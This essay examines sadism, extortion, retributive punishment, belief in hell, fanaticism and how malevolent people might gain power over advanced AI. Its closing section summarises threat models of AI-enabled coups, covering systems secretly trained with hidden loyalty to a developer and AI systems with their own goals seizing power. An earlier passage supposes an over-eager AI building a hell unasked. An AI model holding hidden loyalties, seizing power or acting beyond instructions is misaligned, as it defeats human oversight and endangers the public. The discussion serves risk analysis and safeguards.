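Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether looking angry makes a demand more credible. According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible*, 870 people played an ultimatum game online over one dollar. Each proposer saw a written demand and a short film of the responder's face before making an offer. An angry face raised the average offer when the responder demanded 70% of the money, but not when she demanded half. Reed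 and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, explain that proposers already believed the demand for half, since people often refuse offers below that.

The responder in the films was an actress with a prepared message, so the experiment also suggests that a good performance can raise offers. Frank's theory works only if people can tell who will really become destructive. *Predictably Angry* tested this by photographing responders before they knew what game they would play, then asking observers to compare a responder who had refused a low offer with one who had accepted. It concludes that faces provide a credible signal, though a signal that is informative on average can still leave room for bluffers.

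Bluffing works only if enough threats are real. Suppose the neighbour can't tell whether the man is a sadist who gains 2 from the fire or a bluffer who would never start it. A payment of 2 satisfies either. If a fraction *q* of such threats are real, the neighbour loses 10*q* on average by refusing, so he pays as long as at least a fifth are real. If bluffers push the share below a fifth, he refuses everyone, and the real sadists burn sheds they would have spared for 2.

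Governments have tried bluffing too. Collins mentions Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", the idea that North Vietnam would make concessions if it thought the American president might do anything. The war went on for years, so either the act was unconvincing or the fear it caused was not enough to make North Vietnam concede.

A person could also cultivate real spite. Suppose a man who cares only about money considers acquiring a spite weight of 0.5. When a neighbour gives in, he collects 5.67. When a neighbour refuses, he is now spiteful enough to start the fire, which leaves him 3 poorer. On average, he gains money if neighbours give in more than about 35% of the time. But he can't give up the spite once it stops making him money, and people who know about it may avoid him.

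Theorists disagree about whether this kind of commitment makes sense. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", which critics have attacked severely. Gauthier's idea is roughly that a rational person can adopt a policy of keeping agreements and stick to it even when breaking one would benefit him. But he then has a reason to abandon the policy. This problem is smaller for someone who enjoys carrying out his threats than for someone who merely resolves to, because he is doing what he wants.

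It is also uncertain whether a taste for revenge would spread. In Friedman and Singh's (2008) model, either only non-vengeful people survive in the long run and nobody gains from cooperating, or vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive and people benefit from cooperating. The model is about people who punish wrongdoing, so it gives little support to the idea that threatening innocent neighbours has similar benefits.

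### Extortion or compensation?

A sadist might say that the money he asks for is compensation for a pleasure he is giving up, not extortion. The philosopher Robert Nozick offers a way to judge such claims in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He calls an exchange unproductive if both the buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had never had anything to do with him, and the seller planned the act only to sell his restraint. Paying your neighbour not to put up an ugly building is productive if he really wants to build it, but unproductive if he invented the plan to get your money.

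Nozick would let someone who sells silence charge only for what he gives up. An author who discovers a secret may charge for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out of his book, but not the most that the person with the secret would pay. Nozick adds in a footnote that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently. If burning sheds were lawful, the sadist could presumably ask for the 2 he gives up, but not the 6 he could get by bargaining, and a bluffer could ask for nothing. But Nozick says that enjoying his work doesn't help a racketeer, because he had no right to do the harm in the first place, and the same is true of the man threatening to burn the shed.

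Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, objects to banning exchanges merely because they are unproductive. He thinks the law should forbid a bluff because it is fraud, but allow an honest threat to do something lawful. Banning payments can leave the victim worse off, because a blackmailer who sincerely intends to reveal a secret may do so if he can't sell his silence. But Wysocki's rule would let a cruel person collect money that a bluffer could not, and so would give the bluffer a reason to become cruel.

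In *Spite and Extortion* (2013), Larissa Katz compares two property disputes. In Brooklyn, a developer built flats with windows overlooking a rival's car park. The rival would guarantee the flats light and air only if the developer sold him another plot. When the developer refused, the rival planned a steel sculpture with plates in front of the windows. In Alexandria, Virginia, a building owner who was angry with the city's planners let his building to a sex shop to annoy them. Katz thinks the rival and the Alexandria owner both abused their rights as owners because they made their choices just to cause harm, even though the rival used it as leverage and the Alexandria owner wanted it for its own sake.

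Mitchell Berman, in *Abuse of Property Right Without Political Foundations* (2014), agrees with much of this and says that cases like the one in Brooklyn are blackmail. He rejects Katz's theory of why they are wrong, partly because it covers too much. In one example, a man is about to paint his house yellow, learns that a neighbour he hates would like that, and paints it green. Berman says the man has withheld a benefit but harmed nobody. Katz's theory would count this as an abuse, since the man wasn't judging which use of his house was worthwhile. The spite-weight formula also doesn't separate withholding a benefit from doing harm, because a spiteful person is as pleased by a gain the neighbour misses as by an equal loss. A law against harm would therefore leave him many ways to be spiteful by withholding benefits.

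### When the victim is not at the table

A sadist can also buy suffering from a supplier without threatening anyone. Suppose the suffering is worth 4 to him, costs the supplier 1 to provide, and harms the victim by 10. At a price of 2.50, the sadist and the supplier each gain 1.50. Total welfare falls by 7, or by 11 if the sadist's pleasure isn't counted. Neither trader is bluffing or mistaken, and better communication or more trust between them would only make the deal easier. The victim would be better off if the two hated each other too much to trade.

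The sale goes ahead only because the victim can't take part in the bargaining. He would pay up to 10 to prevent the harm, more than the sadist would pay for it. But a prisoner may have no money, and an animal or a person not yet born can't make an offer. Even a rich victim might have to pay one potential supplier after another.

A right not to be harmed protects the victim better because the traders then need his consent, and their joint gain of 3 can't compensate him for a loss of 10. Nozick proposes a similar test for pollution, allowing it only if those who benefit would pay enough to compensate those it harms. An official could apply this test on behalf of an absent victim, and the trade would fail. But if the sadist gained 12, the traders' joint gain would be 11, which exceeds the victim's loss, and the trade could pass. To forbid it then, the official would have to disregard the sadist's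 pleasure or hold that nobody may inflict such suffering without the victim's consent. Nozick was writing about damage to property and didn't offer the test as a rule for cruelty.

To deter a trade, the expected penalty has to exceed the traders' gain, which may be much less than the victim's loss. If the authorities catch one such trade in ten, penalties totalling more than 30 are enough to cancel a gain of 3. Threats can be deterred in the same way. If burning the shed carries an expected penalty above 2, a sadist who would have gained 2 no longer wants to burn it, so his threat isn't credible and the neighbour keeps his money. A ban on paying such people would discourage bluffers, but the real sadist would still burn the shed.

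Laws against harmful deals are common. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge notes that even voluntary agreements can be illegal, usually because they harm third parties. Courts can apply these laws without working out why the buyer wanted the harm. Disputes over "spite fences", which people build to annoy their neighbours, show that motive is harder to judge. H2O's *Sundowner, Inc. v. King* quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1889 that ownership doesn't include a right to use property solely to injure others. *Two Hundred Years of Spite* (Shoked, 2016) argues that many lawyers are wrong to treat the rule against spite as a test of malicious motive.

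Rights give little protection if the traders control the courts or are not subject to any. The prisoner whom the sadistic ruler buys from a neighbouring government has nobody to appeal to unless another power is willing to intervene.

### Can a sadist be bargained down?

Most sadists presumably also want other things, such as money or safety, so paying them to give up cruelty might be cheap. In the example of the absent victim, the two traders gain only 3 in total. An onlooker who cares a third as much about the victim's suffering as the victim does would pay up to 3.33 to prevent it, so he could offer them enough to call off the deal. If many onlookers each cared slightly, they could split the payment.

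This is a good reply when the taste for cruelty is weak and someone is willing to pay. It works less well when the sadist, like the two rich rulers discussed earlier, is so rich that he cares much less about money but enjoys harm just as much. If money were worth only a tenth as much to the sadist who gains 2 from burning the shed, the money he loses by burning it would reduce his satisfaction by only 0.3. He would then gain 4.7 from the fire and need a payment of 47 to give it up, but the neighbour would still pay no more than 10.

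Regular payments can also attract more threats. If onlookers always pay 3 to save a victim, a supplier who can cheaply find new victims has a reason to keep threatening them, even if no sadist wants to buy. The onlookers could refuse to pay for threats made only to get their money, but they would first have to work out which buyers were real.

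## Retribution and hell as reasons to want suffering

Some people want wrongdoers to suffer because they think wrongdoers deserve it. Philosophers call this general view retributivism. Someone who thinks he is doing justice may refuse a payment that a sadist would take, and many people may agree with him.

### What retributivists claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines retributive justice by three claims: people who commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer a proportionate punishment; it is good in itself if a legitimate authority gives them that punishment, even when no other good comes of it; and it is wrong to punish the innocent, or to punish the guilty more than they deserve.

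The belief that deserved punishment is good in itself can make someone want suffering. Immanuel Kant defended a severe version of this belief in 1797, holding that a murderer must die. He argued that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society, they should first execute the last murderer in prison, even though the execution could no longer protect that society.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore supports the claim with cases that remove the usual benefits of punishment. In one case, a judge has to sentence a rapist who can't rape again because of an illness. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island he has always wanted to visit, and occasionally film him in prison clothes so that the public thinks he is serving a hard sentence. If nobody discovers the trick, this also deters other people. Many still feel that he should get a harsher punishment, and deterrence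 and public safety can't explain why.

Other philosophers accept that the state may punish wrongdoers but deny that punishment is good in itself. According to "negative" retributivism, a criminal forfeits his right not to be punished, but the reason to punish him has to be some benefit, such as deterrence.

| View | Is punishing a wrongdoer good in itself? | What limits the punishment? |
|---|---|---|
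| Pure deterrence | No | Whether more would do more harm than it prevents |
| Negative retributivism | No | The seriousness of the wrong |
| Communicative retributivism | Condemning him is, but making him suffer is not | The seriousness of the wrong |
| Positive retributivism (Kant, Moore) | Yes | The seriousness of the wrong |
| Demand for eternal torment | Yes | Nothing |

Most retributivists differ from sadists in wanting people to suffer only as much as they deserve. Suppose the prisoner in the earlier example deserves to suffer 10 units, and the sadistic ruler would make him suffer 50. A retributivist who assigns +0.5 to each unit of deserved suffering and −0.5 to each unit of undeserved suffering would value the handover at 5 − 20 = −15, so he would try to stop it.

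The limit that proportionality sets on punishment depends on what the punisher counts as a serious wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that illiberal groups can be retributivists too, and that they draw the line between punishable and other wrongs differently. For example, proportionality does little to protect a heretic from people who think heresy is worse than murder.

Retributivists also disagree with the usual way of judging whether an outcome is negative-sum. A punishment that deters nobody lowers total welfare, but a retributivist can accept this and say that justice was worth the loss. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, replies that the word "justice" sounds good whatever it refers to. If we define it as giving wrongdoers the suffering they deserve, a punishment can be just in that sense and still be morally wrong.

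### Does anyone deserve to suffer?

Another objection is that the feeling that wrongdoers should suffer comes from bad motives. Moore himself lists cruelty, envy and sadism among the emotions that may lie behind it. He answers by asking what you would think you deserved if you had committed the crime. Most decent people would feel terribly guilty and think they ought to suffer, and hatred of someone else can't explain that. This is a fair reply, but people also feel guilty about things that weren't their fault, so guilt isn't a reliable guide to what they deserve either.

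The philosopher Gregg Caruso argues that nobody ever deserves to suffer for what they have done, because people's actions result from factors beyond their control, such as genes, upbringing and luck. He adds that harming someone on purpose requires a very strong justification, and that the case for free will is too uncertain to provide one. The state could still detain dangerous people, just as it quarantines people who did nothing to deserve an infectious disease.

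Many philosophers reply that responsibility doesn't require freedom from causes. On their view, a man is responsible for a murder if he understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons. Others argue that people in quarantine wouldn't deserve hardship, so quarantine would have to be comfortable and would deter too few crimes. Caruso's argument from uncertainty is harder to answer, because it works even if free will is quite likely. It also gets stronger as the punishment gets worse. A 10% chance that nobody deserves anything might not rule out a fine, but it is a serious reason not to torture someone.

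Accepting such an argument may not remove the wish. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky does not believe in free will, yet he opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler. He is adamant that he would never want to act on it.

### What ordinary people punish for

People often say that they support punishment because it deters crime. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, tested this by varying the details of offences. If the police rarely catch a certain kind of thief, someone who wants to deter theft should favour longer sentences for those they do catch, because a low chance of being punished weakens the deterrent. Someone who wants thieves to get what they deserve should ignore the detection rate and look at how bad the theft was.

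In Carlsmith and colleagues' first study, with 336 people, punishments depended heavily on how serious the offence was and hardly at all on how common it was or how often offenders got caught. A second study, with 329 people, supported the same model. In a third, with 351 people, participants said they strongly preferred deterrence, but the sentences they gave seemed to depend only on what offenders deserved.

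*Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) tested whether people punish to keep dangerous offenders off the streets rather than for retribution. It varied how likely an offender was to commit similar crimes in the future. This made no difference to the sentences, which again rose with the seriousness of the crime. One of the two experiments had only 54 students, so it could have missed a small effect.

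The gap between what people say and what they do also appears outside student samples. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found in nationally representative samples that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract, but rejected the consequences of those laws. *Why people punish*, in Science News, quotes Carlsmith as saying that people don't seem to know why they punish.

These participants sentenced imaginary criminals at no cost to themselves. In 2014 Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr reported an experiment in which people could pay to punish someone who had broken a social norm. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid even when the offender would never find out about the punishment, so it could not teach or deter him. As in Carlsmith's research, people's accounts of their own retributive motives did not predict how much retributive punishment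 they chose.

Hidden punishment is the best evidence here that people want wrongdoers to be worse off, not just to learn a lesson. But the punishment took away money, and someone who thinks a cheat should not keep his winnings doesn't necessarily want him in pain. An article in Nieman Watchdog uses the psychology of punishment to explain why many people supported harsh interrogation even though experts agreed that torture was useless for gathering intelligence.

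A government could also punish according to public ideas of desert for practical reasons. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's *Putting Desert in Its Place* describes Paul Robinson's theory that people obey the law more readily when its punishments match their sense of justice. An official who believes this may impose deserved punishments without thinking that suffering has any value.

### Punishment without end

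In the traditional Christian doctrine of eternal conscious torment, the damned suffer forever, which is hard to reconcile with proportionate punishment. Even if a person suffered a year of torment for every second of an 80-year life, the punishment would end after about 2.5 billion years. Defenders have answered that a sin against an infinitely great God deserves infinite punishment, or that the damned go on sinning and so keep deserving more punishment.

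A passage in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* says that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, and that this makes their own happiness more delightful. The same part of the work, which his followers compiled after his death, says that the blessed rejoice directly in God's justice and their own escape, and only indirectly in the punishment. Unlike a sadist, who would lose interest if the damned felt nothing, the blessed on this account would be just as happy with any other equally just outcome.

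Many Christians reject eternal torment. Annihilationists believe that God destroys the unredeemed, so their suffering ends, and universalists believe that God eventually saves everyone. The Quran describes hell vividly, while the Sufi tradition emphasizes divine mercy more. The hells of Buddhism and Hinduism are temporary, and suffering there results naturally from what people did rather than from someone choosing to punish them.

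In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 6,485 American adults, 73% believed in heaven and 62% in hell (Christianity Today, 2021). Pew's *Belief in Hell* reports that 59% believed in hell in 2007 and 58% in 2014, based on surveys of more than 35,000 people each, so belief in hell changed little over those years.

Few believers seem to expect to go to hell. Christianity Today (2019) describes a survey of 353 undergraduates at a Christian-affiliated university, in which only 13% thought they would probably end up there. Those who believed in a harsher hell tended to be more confident of avoiding it. Earls (2021), writing for the evangelical organisation Lifeway Research, presents hell as an expression of Jesus's concern for justice, but criticises the common idea that it is only for other people.

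### Who would create hell?

Believing that God punishes people forever is very different from wanting them to be punished forever. A believer may dread hell, pray that it is empty and think that only God has the right to judge, while an atheist may wish that hell existed for mass murderers.

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. They asked whether "we should create" hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In two other questions, they asked whether respondents wanted a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create one if they could.

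Many people agree with such statements without thinking, so the researchers counted only respondents who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
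| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Someone answering at random would have about a 4% chance of being counted in the first row, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these answers. The numbers depend a lot on how strict the test is. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the checks. The samples came from online panels and don't represent whole populations.

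The answers also don't show that one American in eight would actually torture people. Althaus and colleagues suggest that many people may have read the question quickly and simply expressed strong disapproval of evil. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent.

The pattern doesn't follow religion closely. China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, is in the higher group, and mostly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one. Sadism accounts for only about 6% of the variation in wanting to create hell (a correlation of 0.25), so many of those who want a hell are probably not especially sadistic. Statements expressing dogmatism or extreme devotion to a group had correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 with wanting to create hell.

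### Longer sentences through technology

Humans have never been able to punish anyone for longer than a lifetime. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed how technology might change this. Drugs might make a prisoner feel that time was passing more slowly, and life-extending treatments could lengthen life sentences. If a computer could run a copy of a person's mind a million times faster than normal, the copy could serve a 1,000-year sentence in under nine hours. Roache was exploring the ethics of such punishments and did not recommend them.

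Even a convinced retributivist has reasons to object. A thousand years of punishment is more than almost any crime deserves, and a copy may not be the person who committed the crime, in which case the state would be torturing an innocent person.

These technologies would also make punishment much cheaper. A prison needs guards, food and buildings for as long as the sentence lasts, so even a cruel government has a reason to let people go. Althaus and colleagues worry that advanced AI could let a fanatic inflict extreme suffering on a huge scale, perhaps permanently, at very little cost. They also respond to the objection that survey responses are cheap talk, arguing that if a powerful AI asked people what they wanted and then did it, getting their wish would take them no more effort than answering the survey.

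Religious believers would usually consider it blasphemy to build a hell, and Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has called for it. They speculate that some fanatics might nevertheless want to make scripture come true. The Islamic State set some precedent by fighting hard for the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because a religious text named it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. An AI that tried too hard to please a believer might also create the hell he expected to find without being told to, though nobody has evidence of how likely either scenario is.

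### Why payment may not work

A sadist may accept payment to give up cruelty, but a person who thinks suffering is morally required may be insulted by the offer. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods.

Suppose a judge values a prisoner's punishment at 6, and each unit of money he accepts for showing mercy brings him 1 unit of benefit but 1.2 units of shame. Accepting 10 would leave him 2 worse off, and accepting 100 would leave him 20 worse off, even before counting the lost punishment. A sadist who also valued the punishment at 6, but felt no shame about taking the money, would accept 7.

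Experiments suggest that some people react like this judge. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues showed Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students imaginary peace deals in which their own side gave up something sacred. Adding money to a deal increased violent opposition among those who held the issue sacred. Opposition fell when the other side symbolically gave up one of its own sacred values. An apology or a confession might therefore persuade a retributivist who would turn down any sum of money, though it would not persuade a sadist.

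Sacred values can make the object of a dispute impossible to divide. Althaus and colleagues give the example of the site in Jerusalem that Jews revere as the Temple Mount and Muslims as the home of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Fearon thought that side payments could in principle solve most problems of this kind, but people with sacred values refuse such payments.

Refusals to compromise on a sacred value are not always final. Governments that call human life priceless still negotiate over ransoms. Imperial Japan treated surrender as unthinkable but surrendered after two atomic bombs. Sacred values can protect people as well as threaten them. A government that would not sell a prisoner for torture at any price would have refused the sadistic ruler's deal.

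Retributivists can also seek support openly, as when a politician campaigns for harsher punishment, while a sadist usually has to hide what he wants. In the previous section, onlookers who cared about a victim could pay to protect him from a loss of 10. If 1,000 citizens instead each valued his punishment at 0.02, it would be worth 20 to them in total, more than the 10 he would lose, and the government could use taxes to pay for it. Each citizen would have so little at stake that he would hardly bother to check whether the man was guilty.

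### Ideological fanaticism

Most retributivists want to punish a fairly small number of people for a limited time. Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism can remove both limits. They define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of his beliefs, divides humanity into good and evil groups, and is willing to use any means, including violence. Such a person may think everyone who disagrees with him deserves to suffer.

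A fanatic is also hard to negotiate with. He can make believable threats, but people don't trust his promises because they know he thinks they are evil. Hitler, for example, signed a pact with Stalin in 1939 and invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. Fanatics may also want things that leave no room for a deal. A person who values happiness and a person who values wisdom could build a society that has both, but no arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to kill. Malevolent people are usually more selfish and opportunistic, so Althaus and colleagues expect them to be easier to buy off than fanatics.

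They count fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and they attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence to fanatics. They made these classifications themselves and say that many are uncertain. They left out famines they judged unintentional, including those under British rule in India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million.

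In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist objected that liberal states had supported mass murder too. Western powers encouraged the anti-communist purge in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven these killings. That may be right, but if any act that is terrible enough counts as evidence of fanaticism, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

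A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the Mongols conquered and killed on a vast scale because they were much stronger than their victims, not because they thought their victims evil. The response was that a conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and would be open to trade, whereas a fanatic might want endless suffering and refuse to trade. This is a good reason to fear fanatics more than conquerors when the worry is endless punishment. The critic's remedy, spreading power so that potential victims can fight back, would help against both groups.

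## Whether malevolent people reach power over AI

The more power a sadist or a fanatic has, the more suffering he can cause. In their essay on malevolent actors, Althaus and Baumann argue that advanced AI could make this problem much worse. They argue that people with strongly malevolent traits tend to want power, and that some of them get it. Those who did were behind some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and advanced technology could let the next one do more harm for longer.

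The malevolent people psychologists know best are probably not the most dangerous. Many studies of psychopaths use prison inmates. The standard checklist for psychopathy covers cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, but also impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think someone with the first three traits but not the last two is more dangerous, because he can plan, hide his character and stay out of prison. This is plausible, but it means there is little direct evidence about such people.

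### Do callous people rise?

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found only a weak tendency for people with psychopathic traits to become leaders, although newspapers have claimed that one chief executive in five is a psychopath. People with these traits were also slightly less effective as leaders and noticeably worse at inspiring their staff. Men with the traits were slightly more likely to lead and got slightly better ratings, whereas women with them got worse ratings.

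Even a weak correlation between psychopathic traits and career success can make highly psychopathic people overrepresented at the very top. Suppose both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1 (a figure chosen only for illustration). The most psychopathic 1% of the population would then make up about 2.3% of the most successful thousandth, which is more than double their share of the population but still a small minority. The real relationship may not be so simple. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate amount of these traits may help leaders, because bold people can make hard decisions when others are afraid.

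The link that Landay and colleagues found also depends on how researchers define becoming a leader. In *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021) note that it holds for rank, speed of promotion and number of leadership posts held, but not for coworkers' ratings of who would make a good leader. Callous people may be better at impressing the people who promote them than their coworkers.

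Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 750 students in Singapore. Those with higher combined scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism were somewhat more likely to plan to lead (a correlation of 0.19). They were less willing to lead if it brought them no personal benefit.

People who want power don't always get it. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (2023) reports that cynical people have a stronger desire to dominate others, but were less likely to reach leadership positions in a sample of about 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years. By contrast, *Narcissism and Leadership*, which pools earlier research, reports that narcissists are more likely than others to become leaders, apparently because they are outgoing, but are no more effective in the role.

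Sadism probably helps people gain power much less than ambition or callousness does. *Everyday sadism in the business area* describes it as arguably the only dark trait that gives no advantage in reaching goals, since sadists may ignore the consequences of what they do. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the claim fits the evidence that sadists will go to some trouble to hurt people. A manager who torments his staff for pleasure makes enemies and gains nothing for his career, unless his employer rewards cruelty, as a secret police force might. But the dark traits tend to occur together, so a sadist could rise through charm and ruthlessness, then indulge his cruelty once nobody can punish him for it.

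Most of this research is about students and employees in ordinary organisations. An unstable dictatorship may select for callousness much more strongly, because people who are reluctant to murder or betray others are at a serious disadvantage there. Suppose 1% of a ruling party's officials would betray their friends, and this makes them twice as likely as the others to survive each of five purges. They would then make up about 24% of the survivors. Nobody has measured the real advantage, but the example shows how the effect of a modest one can grow over repeated purges.

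### Judging leaders from a distance

Experts do rate elected strongmen as more callous than other politicians. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, asked more than 1,800 scholars about candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with about six scholars rating each candidate. They compared 14 leaders whom they considered autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, with 143 other candidates. The scale runs from 0 to 4:

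| Trait | 14 strongmen | All 143 others | The 59 others on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The gap in psychopathy shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.5 when the leaders are compared with other right-wing candidates. The scholars leaned somewhat to the left, which may have affected their ratings. A more serious problem is that they knew how these leaders treated opponents and the press. Nai and Toros chose the 14 leaders for much the same conduct, so the high scores may partly reflect how they were chosen.

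All 14 strongmen had also won office, so the comparison can't show whether callousness helped them win. Narcissism is common among other politicians too. Emmanuel Macron, for example, was not one of the 14 but scored above 3.5 for narcissism. Nai and Toros did not measure sadism.

The evidence about Hitler, Stalin and Mao is more vivid but harder to check. Althaus and Baumann cite a remark by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that Hitler loved a film showing the execution of men who had plotted to kill him and had it played again and again. If this is true, Hitler enjoyed their deaths, but he may have been enjoying revenge. Speer also had good reason to distance himself from Hitler after the war. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who caused great harm.

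People who dealt with these rulers at the time often misjudged them. Churchill said Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. Professional training may not help much either. In 1964 more than a thousand American psychiatrists told a magazine that Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate they had never examined, was psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater sued the magazine and won.

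### Did their personalities cause the harm?

Even if all three dictators were malevolent, other causes might explain most of the killing. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This suggests the ruler mattered, though the later leaders also governed a richer country whose people had already seen the effects of terror.

Better evidence comes from leaders who die of natural causes in office, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with politics. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that economic growth changed after such deaths, particularly in autocracies. So individual rulers seem to matter where little constrains them, but we can't tell from growth rates which of their traits made the difference.

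Some evidence on a smaller scale links character to harm. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combined 24 samples totalling 5,498 people and found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and their destructive behaviour towards their organisations or staff. If the same employees rated both, dislike of a boss could inflate the correlation.

Althaus and Baumann accept that extreme ideologies have plausibly affected history more than rulers' personalities have. But they argue that millions of people already work against such ideologies, while few work on malevolence, and that malevolent people are attracted to violent ideologies and can make them worse. Power may also make people crueller. To the extent that it does, testing people before they take office will do less good than removing them regularly.

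### Screening people for power

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat. Governments and companies could use them to choose leaders, and AI developers could use them to choose the people whose feedback trains powerful systems. Questionnaires are unsuitable because candidates can lie. Former colleagues know more, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Waiting for complaints doesn't work well either, because victims often find another job instead of reporting an abusive boss, according to Iowa State University. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would have to develop them using diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who have avoided diagnosis.

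Even a fairly good test would reject many innocent people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test wrongly rejects 10% of the others. The table shows the results if the test catches 80% of the malevolent candidates, and if most of them learn to fool it.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent people rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Other people rejected | 98 | 98 |
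| Malevolent share of those rejected | 14% | 4% |
| Malevolent share of those who pass | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The better test cuts the share of malevolent candidates from 2% to about 0.5%. An organisation with one important post to fill might think this worthwhile, since it would still have 886 people to choose from. But the test would also wrongly reject 98 people, so a bad score should lead to closer investigation, not a public diagnosis. The worse test wrongly rejects just as many people and barely reduces the risk.

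Governments could also abuse such tests. Soviet psychiatrists declared dissidents mentally ill, and a ruler who controlled a test for malevolence could similarly disqualify his rivals. If most people who fail the test are not malevolent, outsiders would struggle to tell a rigged result from an honest mistake. People also believe more readily that their political opponents are malevolent than that their allies are, so an accusation based on a test might only deepen a political conflict.

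Screening for malevolence works only when somebody else decides who gets the job. It wouldn't stop a founder who controls an AI company's board, or a general who takes power by force. Voters could demand that candidates be screened, but some may like a ruthless leader.

### When a ruler no longer needs helpers

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. This gives other people something to bargain with. Suppose a sadistic ruler would gain 6 from persecuting a minority but lose 10 from the mutiny it would provoke. He holds back. If machines can do the soldiers' work, he loses nothing from a mutiny, and he may no longer need anything that others can offer in return for restraint.

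Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), where they warn about AI systems loyal to one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson describes three ways to take power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

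| Danger | How it could help someone seize power | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one person | AI soldiers and officials carry out orders that people would refuse | Build systems that refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them |
| Hidden loyalty | Systems seem to serve the public, but a developer has secretly trained them to serve him | Let independent teams inspect the training and test the systems |
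| Exclusive access | A few insiders use much better AI than anyone else has to plan, hack or persuade | Give courts, legislators and other organisations access too |

Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to keep secret. If a coup requires 100 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. With five plotters and enough obedient machines, it is 77%. (This assumes that each person decides independently.)

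Malevolent people may be more willing than others to try to seize power, though others might also do so out of ambition or because they fear that someone worse will do it first. Suppose 20 people are in a position to seize power. One is malevolent and has a 20% chance of trying, while each of the other 19 has a 1% chance. The malevolent person would then account for about half of the expected attempts. A small proportion of malevolent leaders could therefore matter a great deal, even if Landay and colleagues are right that malevolent people have little advantage in getting promoted.

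Someone who replaces human helpers with AI also has to trust the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to take power instead, because he couldn't easily use people to control the systems. This risk might deter a cautious plotter but is less likely to deter a psychopathic one, since psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking. For the same reason, Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent developers to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

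### Rules, whistleblowers and divided authority
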